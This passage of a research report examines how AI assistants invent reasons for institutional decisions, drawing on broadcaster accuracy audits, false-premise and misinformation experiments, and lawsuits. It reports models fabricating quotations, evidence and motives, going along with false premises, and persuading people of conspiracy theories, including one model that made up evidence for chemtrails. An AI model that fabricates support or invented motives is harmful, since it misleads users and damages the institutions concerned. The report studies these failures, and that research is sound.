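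Altered quotations are easier to identify, and they can misstate an institution's own reasons. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In one, the European Parliament had said about Türkiye that its criteria for EU membership were not up for negotiation, but Perplexity changed the statement to say that the criteria "remain unmet". This changed the reason for keeping Türkiye out from the Parliament's refusal to negotiate to Türkiye's failure to meet the criteria.

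The assistants in the study refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. The EBU and BBC had chosen the 30 main questions partly because the broadcasters had published material that answered them, so the assistants rarely had good reason to refuse. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how they respond when the record contains no answer. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini "tries to fill the gap with explanation" when the accurate answer was that nobody knew. That describes a confabulated explanation almost exactly, but it is one comment on one question.

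There are other reasons for caution. Every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this led Gemini to credit broadcasters with things they had not reported. The share of answers that presented opinion as fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, probably partly because journalists applied the ratings differently. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organizations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents bias against one company, but the journalists could still be biased against AI assistants in general.

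### Have the assistants improved?

The BBC had run a smaller study with answers from December 2024, so it could compare its own results. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Problems with telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, while accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The actual improvement may have been greater, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones. However, the samples were fairly small (362 and 237 answers), and the two rounds used different questions.

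When the EBU (2025) published the larger study, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the October 2025 figures were still in use the following summer. Those figures, including the 45%, describe GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are several generations behind the models now on sale.

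### Firms and central banks

The evidence hardly covers firms. The broadcasters did ask what the chipmaker Nvidia is famous for, and half the sources in one of Gemini's answers came from Nvidia itself. The German broadcaster DW thought the answer read like a press release. An assistant that relied on a company's website in the same way to explain a factory closure would probably present the company's stated reason as its real motive, but the study included no such question.

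In the nearest example, the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity correctly attributed the strike to a pay dispute, but it added quotations from the union and the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere, and it reworded a real quotation from the union's leader. A test that scored only the reason would have marked this answer correct despite the false evidence.

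Comparable tests on company filings or central bank decisions are hard to find, although central banks would be convenient to study. The Bank of England has nine rate-setters and eight scheduled meetings a year, so its new minutes should supply 72 votes a year, each with a stated reason. Researchers could ask a model why Lombardelli or Mann voted as she did and compare the answer with her own words. This would measure how often the model misreports stated reasons. To measure how often it confabulates explanations, researchers would also need decisions with no recorded reasons, and would have to count how often the model gave a reason anyway.

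## Do questions that ask why raise the risk?

Asking a model why an institution did something probably makes the model more likely to invent a reason, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Several experiments show that models often go along with false assumptions in a question. Almost all of these experiments use assumptions about what happened, such as whether a judge dissented, and few have questions that ask for a reason.

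### What a "why" question assumes

"Why did the committee close the library?" is an explanation-seeking prompt, meaning a request that asks why something was done. It takes two things for granted:

- The committee closed the library.
- There is a reason that somebody can know and report.

Linguists call each of these a presupposition, something a question takes for granted without asserting it. Answering as though it were true is called accommodation. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary knows that France has no king but replies "65", she accommodates his mistake, and he will think she shares his belief.

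Accepting the premise of a "why" question is usually harmless, since most people who ask why a committee closed a library know that it did. But if the committee never closed the library, "to save money" explains something that didn't happen. The same answer is a confabulated explanation if the committee did close the library but left no record of its reasons.

Questions without the word "why" can make the same two assumptions. "What was the committee's reason for closing the library?" assumes that the committee closed the library and that it had a reason, while "Did the committee record a reason for closing the library?" assumes only the closure.

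"Why" questions also leave a contrast unstated. Someone who asks why the Bank of England held its rate in November 2025 may mean why it didn't cut the rate, or why it didn't raise it. "Because inflation might persist" could answer only the first question, since persistent inflation is a reason to raise rates. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) describes an experiment on how people and language models fill in this contrast. Participants learn that Sally opened a window, see the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and choose what the questioner meant. The main hypothesis is that people choose the alternative that, in hindsight, they would most have expected. A model that chooses the wrong contrast may give a well-documented reason that answers a different question. A grader should count this as a misunderstanding rather than an invented reason.

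### The Ginsburg question

The standard legal example is "Why did Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?", which appears in Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024). Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell*, the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling, so any reason a model gives for her dissenting is false.

Even without a "why" question, a model can invent both a decision and a reason for it that nobody has suggested. Romoser's *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell* describes how the legal news site SCOTUSblog asked ChatGPT 50 questions in January 2023. One was a neutral request to name and summarize three of Ginsburg's noteworthy opinions. ChatGPT listed a dissent in *Obergefell* and added that she had wanted to leave the issue to the states. When asked directly in a new chat whether she had dissented, it got the answer wrong again and then wavered.

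Stanford HAI used the "why" version to illustrate a problem that Dahl and colleagues had measured with other questions. They asked models about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and asked what year the Supreme Court overruled cases it had never overruled. They counted an answer as an error if it supplied the requested information. The table compares the models' error rates on these questions with their error rates on questions without a false assumption.

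| Model | Errors when the question had a false assumption | Errors on ordinary legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 72% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 88% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on ordinary questions but accepted false assumptions more often. Llama 2 does very well in the first column only because it rejected almost everything. It often claimed that a real case or justice did not exist, and Dahl and colleagues counted this as a successful rejection. When they showed it a few sample questions and then asked whether 15,000 real cases existed, it was wrong about virtually all of them.

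Comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of a false assumption, because their questions asked for different facts. The false-assumption questions also didn't ask for reasons, and a model could fail one just by giving a year.

In March 2025, SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* repeated the test with three later OpenAI models. None listed the false Ginsburg dissent, and ChatGPT kept its answer when the writer tried to cast doubt on it. The share of correct answers rose from 42% in 2023 to 58% for GPT-4o, 72% for o3-mini and 90% for o1. This is good evidence that the models had better information about the Court, but weaker evidence that they had become better at detecting false assumptions, because the Ginsburg error was famous by then.

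SCOTUSblog's test also included a "why" question with a true premise: "Why doesn't the Supreme Court allow cameras in the courtroom?" *We asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the Supreme Court* gives the annotated answers. In 2023, ChatGPT answered, among other things, that the Court had said it wanted to protect the "privacy and dignity" of people involved in its cases. The annotators found no evidence that the Court had given this reason. This error is much closer to the subject of this report than the Ginsburg error, because ChatGPT invented a stated reason for a real policy.

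In 2025 GPT-4o supported its answer to the camera question with quotations it attributed to the justices. Chief Justice Roberts never said the words it attributed to him, and it seems to have combined remarks by Justices Kennedy and Scalia into one quotation from Kennedy. The other two models gave similar reasons without quoting anyone. SCOTUSblog noted that GPT-4o often added unrequested details, which gave it more chances to be wrong. A neutral question about cameras might have produced the same quotations, so this example doesn't show that the word "why" caused the error.

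### False assumptions about political parties

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models correct false assumptions about politics. They used 38 policy claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool for which parties state whether they agree with each claim. This gave them verified positions for four parties.

The questions were all in German and were of two kinds. Direct questions asked whether a party supported a policy. Loaded questions assumed the opposite of the party's real position, using verbs such as "discover" or "resent". One asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD was *not* in favor of permanent border controls between EU countries, although it is. Each model gave 2,646 answers to loaded questions. Seven annotators, including the researchers, judged whether each answer went along with the false assumption, rejected it or was unclear.

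| Model | Accommodated | Unclear | Rejected | Direct questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 61.6% |

Gaps in knowledge explain some of these failures, especially for the two small models. But GPT-4o often failed on positions it had answered correctly when the question wasn't loaded. The researchers asked about each position six times, three in a positive form and three in a negative one. Where GPT-4o was right all six times, it rejected the falsehood in all three of its answers to a loaded question in only 53% of cases.

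The direct questions also provide a rough test of wording. GPT-4o correctly answered no 63.6% of the time when asked whether a false claim was true, but it rejected false claims only 38.1% of the time when the question assumed them. Counting every unclear answer as a rejection would raise the second figure to only 58.6%. The comparison is inexact because the researchers graded the two kinds of answers differently, but it suggests that assuming a falsehood in a question is riskier than asking whether it is true.

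Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, which fits this theory but would also fit a simpler habit of saying yes.

These were all yes-or-no questions. "Why does the AfD oppose border controls?" would assume the same falsehood, so models would probably accommodate it too, but they would also have to supply a motive. Llama came close to supplying one without being asked. Asked about resentment, it said there were signs that many voters were angry *because* the AfD opposed border controls. The experiment didn't test the assumption that a reason exists, and the researchers didn't analyze the answers they collected to questions with true assumptions.

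### From neutral questions to demands for evidence

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) is the largest comparison of neutral and leading prompts cited here. It uses about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, with five versions of a prompt about each. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the least leading version asked the model to verify the claim, and the most leading told it to compile a report confirming it.

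The table shows how often three models correctly rejected false claims. All three used reasoning, meaning they wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| What the prompt did | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the claim was true | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| Suggested it was true and asked for more information | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Treated it as established and asked for evidence | 63% | 67% | 76% |
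| Asked for an article supporting it | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| Demanded a report supporting it, with evidence | 30% | 63% | 59% |

Reasoning made models 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Those figures average all five wordings, including the neutral one, so some of the failures are ordinary mistakes not caused by a leading prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of false claims when the prompt was neutral and 41% when it demanded a report, so the change of prompt added about 25 points. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 80% to 91% between the same two prompts, which suggests that stronger prompts made it more likely to accept a claim, whether or not it was true.

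Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them, to see how these failures happened. In 57% of cases the reasoning expressed uncertainty, but the model usually then made small errors while gathering support for the claim, relied on them in later steps and reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of cases the reasoning showed the model presenting evidence selectively, omitting contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts.

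About 12% of the 240 answers included fabricated evidence. Almost all of these came from the two strongest kinds of prompt, which supplied half of the sample, so roughly a quarter of the failures from those prompts included fabrication. A demand for a well-sourced report makes fabrication more likely because, if the claim is false, the model has to either challenge the request or invent support. Sathyanathan and colleagues think that models may assume the user wants agreement, and training that rewards guessing could add to the problem.

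The stronger prompts also changed the task. Someone who asks for an article confirming a claim may want a one-sided draft, so some of the apparent gullibility could just be following instructions. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and another graded the answers, though its grades closely matched those of human annotators.

A request such as "Write a briefing, with sources, showing that the council closed the library to save money" resembles the strongest prompts. A plain "why" question is milder because it assumes only that the library closed, without suggesting a particular reason or demanding sources. Applying the 41% failure rate to ordinary questions about institutions would be a mistake.

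Reasoning can also make models more decisive, which may be a disadvantage when the evidence about a motive is mixed. For claims labeled as partly true or uncertain, the right response was to take no firm side. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 18.5% of the time without reasoning and only 5% with it, but the two Qwen models improved slightly with reasoning.

### Does it matter more whether an answer exists?

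Some evidence also suggests that presuppositions by themselves do little harm. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, analyzed 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They had GPT-4o answer six rewordings of each question and classified the question as safe, borderline or risky according to how many answers seemed wrong. They tested whether features of the question's language predicted its risk.

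They reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no association, above 1 means more risk and below 1 means less. The ratio was 1.06 for questions with a presupposition, compared with 2.38 for questions that weren't specific enough. For questions that had an answer, it was 0.33, so their odds of being in a riskier category were about a third of those for unanswerable questions.

The weak result for presuppositions is consistent with the other experiments. Ordinary questions contain many true presuppositions, and "When did the library close?" shouldn't cause an error if the library did close. The danger comes from false ones. If whether a question can be answered matters as much as these figures suggest, the riskier assumption in "Why did the committee close the library?" may be that somebody can know the reason.

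Watson and colleagues' study measured correlations, so its result is only a hint. They warn that it can't show that answerability itself reduced errors, because answerable and unanswerable questions differed too much in other ways. They also didn't measure whether a question asked "why".

### What does it cost to check assumptions?

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that making models check every assumption in a question, to avoid errors caused by false ones, can make their answers worse overall. They compared plain answering with methods for catching false assumptions. Some methods told the model to look for them, some extracted and fact-checked each assumption, and others changed the model itself. They tested these methods on four sets of questions with models from five families.

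Methods that handled false assumptions better generally did worse on sound questions, because the fact-checking step rejected too many true assumptions. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 96 of 100 false assumptions in questions about cancer but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on questions about general facts, rejecting 281 of 300 false assumptions and accepting 229 of 300 true ones. Without documents to consult, the small model OLMo 3 7B rejected 289 of 300 false assumptions but accepted only 45 of 300 true ones. A model that rejected everything would score perfectly on the false assumptions, as Llama 2 nearly did in the legal test.

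The overall effect depends on how often real questions contain false assumptions. The researchers checked 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false assumptions in about 13. They then combined the scores for both kinds of question, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

*overall score* = 0.13 × *V*_F + 0.87 × *V*_T

Here *V*_F is the average score on questions with false assumptions, and *V*_T is the average on sound questions. A method that raises *V*_F by 2 points adds 0.26 to the overall score. Lowering *V*_T by 0.3 points cancels that gain, because 0.87 × 0.3 is also about 0.26. With these weights, plain answering did best.

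The 13% figure comes from only 100 questions, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Earlier studies of natural questions found 21% and 25%. At 25%, a loss of about 0.67 points on sound questions would cancel a 2-point gain on questions with false assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge may make more false assumptions about medicine or law. Their formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, which seems wrong for some uses. A journalist might accept several unnecessary objections to avoid publishing one invented motive.

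Noticing a false assumption also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. The chatbot that caught the most false premises (80%) ranked second for accuracy on misleading questions. The most accurate one caught only 59% but was better at finding the right information. Good search can make up for poor detection, but only if someone has published the answer.

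Weak checks could cause a similar problem with reasons. A model that rejected every reason it could not verify might stop inventing motives, but it might also deny that the Bank of England had explained a vote, even though the minutes contain a paragraph from every member. "I found no recorded reason" is safer than "There was no reason" because it would still be true if a document turned up later.

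### The missing experiment

Models challenge a false claim less often when a prompt assumes it is true than when the prompt asks whether it is. Demanding supporting evidence can also lead models to fabricate it. But no published study seems to compare "why" and "what" questions about the same institutional decisions, so the effect of asking "why" is still unknown.

A direct test would use only decisions that really happened, so the first assumption would always be true. It would vary whether the reasons were available and how the question was worded. This table gives a good answer for each combination, using the library as an example.

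| Question | Reasons published | Reasons sealed | No reasons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the committee decide about the library? | It closed the library. | It closed the library. | It closed the library. |
| Why did the committee close the library? | The published reasons, attributed to the committee | The committee has not made its reasons public. | I found no recorded reason. |
| Does the record say why the committee closed the library? | Yes, followed by the reasons | Not in the public record | I found no recorded reason. |

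Researchers could take the published reasons from the Bank of England's votes. For sealed reasons, they could choose minutes that an institution plans to release later and collect the models' answers before the release. Decisions without recorded reasons are harder to find, because private papers may exist. One possible source is the US Supreme Court's emergency orders, which are commonly brief and unexplained, according to the annotations in *We asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the Supreme Court*. Researchers could treat these orders as having no public reason and move a case to the sealed group if private papers turned up.

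A study would mainly measure how often answers present an unsupported reason as known. A "what" question would probably produce fewer invented reasons simply because it produces fewer reasons of any kind, so researchers should also report what share of the reasons given were unsupported. Comparing "Why did the committee close the library?" with "Does the record say why?" would be more informative, because both invite a reason but only the first assumes that one is available.

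Suppose that when no reasons are on record, a model invents one in 60% of answers to the "why" question and 20% of answers to the question about the record. Suppose also that when the reasons are public, the figures are 10% and 8%. The "why" wording then adds 40 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, so it would be dangerous mainly when no reasons are on record. If it added about the same amount in both cases, the wording would be causing errors even when the answer was available.

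Each question should start a new conversation, and all answers should have the same length limit, since longer answers have more room for invented details. The questions should also specify the contrast, for example by asking why the committee closed the library *instead of shortening its hours*. Researchers should run the test with and without web search. If each wording had its own set of decisions, researchers would need about 350 decisions per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in invented reasons from 30% to 40%. Asking all three questions about each decision would probably reduce that number.

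Once the minutes of the sealed decisions became public, researchers could also compare them with the model's earlier answers to see how often an unsupported guess was right, though minutes may omit a private motive. The published decisions would show whether the more cautious wording, "Does the record say why?", leads models to overlook published reasons. If it did that while reducing invented reasons, it would have the same drawback as the checks that Wang and colleagues tested.

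## What do invented motives do to public belief and politics?

If a chatbot invents the claim that the Bank of England held its rate to wait for the Budget, a reader may conclude that the Bank is less independent of the government than it should be. An invented reason can do this kind of damage only if people believe it, keep relying on it after any correction, and let it change their view of the institution. Experiments give some support to each step, though the effects are often modest. But these experiments used news headlines, conspiracy theories and accounts of made-up fires, and no published study seems to have tested any of the steps with a reason that a chatbot invented for an institution's decision.

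### Why a false cause can outlast its correction

People often keep explaining an event by a cause they have learned is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, participants read a series of fictional reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying the closet was empty. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave versions of these reports to 81 students, asked them questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and counted the answers that relied on the paint and gas.

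| What the students read | Average number of answers relying on paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 |
| An empty closet from the start and evidence of arson | 2.10 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. Adding another cause removed about three quarters of the gap between these students and those who had never read about paint and gas in the closet.

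In another experiment, with 61 students, some read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this but rarely used it to explain the fire. So the false information seems to persist because it explains something, as an invented reason for a decision always does. Only 13% of the students in this experiment blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, but many more relied on them in other answers. A survey that only asked people whether they believed an invented reason could therefore miss much of its influence.

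Later work suggests the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Johnson and Seifert's better-known 1994 article reported an experiment with a very large effect, *d* = 1.52, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and found *d* = 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. They also describe two earlier experiments that found no difference between people who had read the false cause and a control group, but the control group's text in those experiments also mentioned the paint and gas while explaining that the closet was empty.

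*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, misinformation had only a slight influence after a correction (*r* = −.05). The influence may be larger in politics. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a review of 65 tests, found that corrections reduced belief less in politics (*r* = .15) than in health (*r* = .27). Corrections also worked much less well on real-world misinformation (*r* = .14) than on claims that researchers had made up (*r* = .48).

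It is also unclear whether a false motive would keep influencing people after a retraction, as a false cause of a fire does. A motive explains an event, but it is also a claim about someone's character. *Did he or didn't he?* tested false claims about a fictional man named John, including one that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and found only mixed evidence of this lasting influence.

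### When there is no true reason to offer instead

Some of these experiments come closer to institutional decisions. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a scenario in which a report on the shutdown of a waterworks first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals in the water, then states that there is no evidence against it. Participants in such experiments typically still agree that the company did it and should take responsibility.

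In *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) tested whether another explanation for an event would correct a false belief about it better than a denial. The other explanation worked better, even when unusually strong evidence backed the denial. They explain that people draw conclusions about an event from whatever causes they have available, so a denial that leaves the event unexplained may not be enough.

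Invented reasons are harder to correct when the real ones are not on record. Anyone correcting a false account of a Bank of England vote can offer the members' own written explanations instead. But if a committee closed a library and left no record of its reasons, a person correcting a false account can honestly say only that the reasons weren't recorded. The same was true when X suspended Grok without giving a specific explanation. An institution can fill the gap by publishing a reason, but that reason may be misleading, as Wilbur Ross's was in the census case.

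Admitting that nobody knows a motive can still help. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. The 472 participants all suspected a conspiracy. They either talked with a model instructed to reduce that belief, talked with a model about something else, or read a list of the known facts.

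The conversation about the shooting lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unrelated conversation, and by 5.6 points compared with the list. The model used fewer facts and arguments than models do against older conspiracy theories, and put more emphasis on how little anyone knew yet. The conversation did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was no clear one. So a correction can lower belief without offering another cause, but a drop of 7 points leaves most of a strong belief in place.

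Repeating the false reason while correcting it probably does no harm. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers relied less on a false cause when the correction reminded them of it. A correction such as "The minutes don't show that the committee closed the library to save money" may therefore work better than one that doesn't mention money.

### Do explanations from a chatbot convince people?

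*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a false explanation is more convincing than a false label. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their ratings. About half of the participants saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE". The others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Roughly half of the feedback was deceptive.

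In an earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. But this comparison may understate how persuasive honest explanations are, because someone who has already rated a true headline as true has little room to change that rating when the AI agrees.

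People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. People resisted explanations that didn't logically support the label, but this would offer little protection against most invented motives, since saving money, for example, is a logical reason to close a library.

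The experiment used only 28 headlines, and the researchers selected the explanations for relevance and quality, so ordinary chatbot answers might be less convincing. The trivia test in the earlier version also deserves some caution. In one of its examples, "The black box in a plane is black" counts as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange counts as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

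Longer explanations can also make people more confident without making them better judges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. In experiments with 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence level.

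Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data favored a difference between long and short explanations over no difference by a factor of 25. The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person would rate a random right answer above a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

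People were less confident in an answer when it began with "I am not sure", and they judged answers more accurately when this wording matched the model's internal probability of being right. That probability may be less useful for motives, because a model could assign a high probability to a common reason for closing libraries without having any evidence about the particular closure.

A much smaller study had a similar result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

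No participant in these experiments was asked why an institution had acted. The results suggest that an invented reason could make a whole answer more convincing, especially if the reason is detailed. Participants could also have checked most of the claims outside the experiment, but readers often have no way to check an institution's motive.

### Does talk of motives make people cynical?

Some news presents politics as a strategic game and focuses more on politicians' motives and tactics than on their policies. *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* combined 54 findings from 32 studies of this coverage, with 38,658 respondents. The coverage increased political cynicism by *d* = 0.32, so the average person who saw it was more cynical than about 63% of those who didn't. It also reduced knowledge about the substance of politics by a similar amount (*d* = −0.31). There was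 no evidence that it reduced political participation.

*Media in the game of politics* (2008) reports two experiments in which news about strategy made people more cynical than news about issues. A chatbot that explains a ministry's decision as a bid for votes might well have the same effect.

However, these studies compared different kinds of news coverage, not invented motives with real ones. Accurate reporting on political tactics can also make people cynical, sometimes with good reason. For example, a reader who learned how Ross's staff had searched for a rationale would probably trust the Commerce Department less.

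Many invented motives are dull or flattering. If a model told readers that Ross just wanted to protect voting rights, it would make them too trusting. The overall effect on cynicism therefore depends on which motives models tend to invent, and nobody seems to have counted them. Even a flattering motive could leave people knowing less about policy if a chatbot described the motive and said less about what the institution decided.

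### Can a chatbot persuade people of a hidden motive?

Conspiracy theories often give a government or another powerful group a secret motive, so experiments on them come fairly close to testing what invented motives do to public belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

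| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Like the last three models, GPT-5.2 had permission to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points.

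One participant was unsure whether "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior", a theory that attributes both a secret program and a motive to the government. Standard GPT-4o endorsed the theory and made up evidence for it, and the participant's confidence rose from 49% to 99%. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected its claims, confidence fell to 10%. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and its changes in confidence were far larger than the average changes.

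The models were persuasive even without making many false claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points when arguing for a theory. It could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. An answer that gives the right date, vote and link before adding an unsupported motive could mislead people in a similar way.

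Corrections worked much better here than in the warehouse experiments. In the first study, belief after the correction was 5.8 points lower than before the conversation that had promoted the theory. But these corrections came immediately, addressed each false claim, and could sometimes include another explanation. For example, the model's explanation to the chemtrails participant was that the trails are contrails, ordinary condensation from aircraft. Someone correcting an invented motive may have no such explanation to offer.

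The models in these experiments were also trying to persuade people over several messages, while most people who ask why a council closed a library want a quick answer. A single answer would probably have less effect on someone who already had a view. It might have more effect on someone who had never thought about the council's motives, since they would have no other explanation to compare it with.

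People were more cautious about posting. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points with each model, but neither increase was statistically significant. Across the four newer models, arguing against a theory reduced that proportion by 24 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may worry about sharing something false. They might worry less about an ordinary invented reason, such as a council's wish to save money, because it doesn't sound like a conspiracy theory.

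### Chatbots' claims about government motives

Three answers from the 2025 tests by European broadcasters and the BBC gave motives that differ in how well the evidence supports them. As far as the public evidence shows, Copilot's reason for Elon Musk's resignation as Trump's adviser was invented. Perplexity's description of Trump's tariff formula as "politically motivated" is disputable. Gemini misdescribed the US tariffs on Canada and Mexico, but there is good evidence that fentanyl, which it linked to them, was the White House's stated reason, though it may not have been the real motive. The journalists were checking the answers for errors, so their results don't show whether ordinary readers would have believed them. The Grok suspension provides a little evidence of belief, since some news outlets repeated the chatbot's reasons as fact.

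### Would people hear invented motives anyway?

People already hear invented motives from politicians, commentators and one another. A survey cited by Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that within a week of the attempt on Trump's life, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard that it was staged, and 38% had heard that Democratic operatives had planned it. About one in nine believed each theory. A chatbot that says the motive is unknown could leave these people better informed than their usual sources do.

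The same researchers repeated their experiment with 1,042 people after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. Talking with the model lowered belief in a conspiracy by about 7.5 points compared with an unrelated conversation. Neither experiment produced reliable evidence that the effect differed between Republicans and Democrats.

The longer-term results are mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on his property. Participants who had discussed the first attempt with the model were less likely to think the truth about the second incident would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

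This evidence makes it hard to argue that chatbots are bad for political understanding overall. But the models that corrected people had instructions to do so. A chatbot without such instructions may repeat a partisan theory or add one of its own, and it may also omit the theory's source. When Mel Stride blamed the Chancellor for high interest rates, listeners knew he was an opposition politician and could discount the claim. If a chatbot gave the same reason without naming him, its users would not know that the claim came from an opposition politician.

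An experiment could measure how an invented motive affects trust in a council, and whether the motive's source makes a difference. Researchers could show people a real council decision that has no recorded reason, along with the same invented motive attributed to either an opposition politician, a named chatbot or an unnamed source. They could then tell people that the motive was invented, and ask how much they trusted the council that day and a month later. Comparing their answers with those of a group that read about the decision without any motive would show whether the correction had restored trust.

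## How are firms and public bodies harmed, and what remedies do they have?

Firms have lost customers because of things language models made up about them, and several victims have won court orders or are suing for damages. Most of the falsehoods in these cases are invented facts. Invented motives are harder to sue over because courts often treat claims about motives as opinions. In the US and England, public bodies generally can't sue for defamation, though named officials sometimes can. Most institutions can do little more than ask for a correction and publish their real reasons.

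### Four documented cases

| Case | What the model stated | Kind of falsehood | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (2025) | A security policy was logging users out. | An invented fact, given as a reason | Cancellations | Apology from a co-founder |
| Consulting firms in Australia (2023) | The firms had committed misconduct. | Facts | Damage to reputation, with no sum claimed | Apology from the academics who repeated it |
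| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceiving customers. | A fact, with a reason attached | $24.7 million claimed for 2024 | Back in state court since January 2026 |
| *Campact v. xAI* | Campact got much of its money from the federal government. | A fact | No loss needed for an injunction | Interim injunction, September 2025 |

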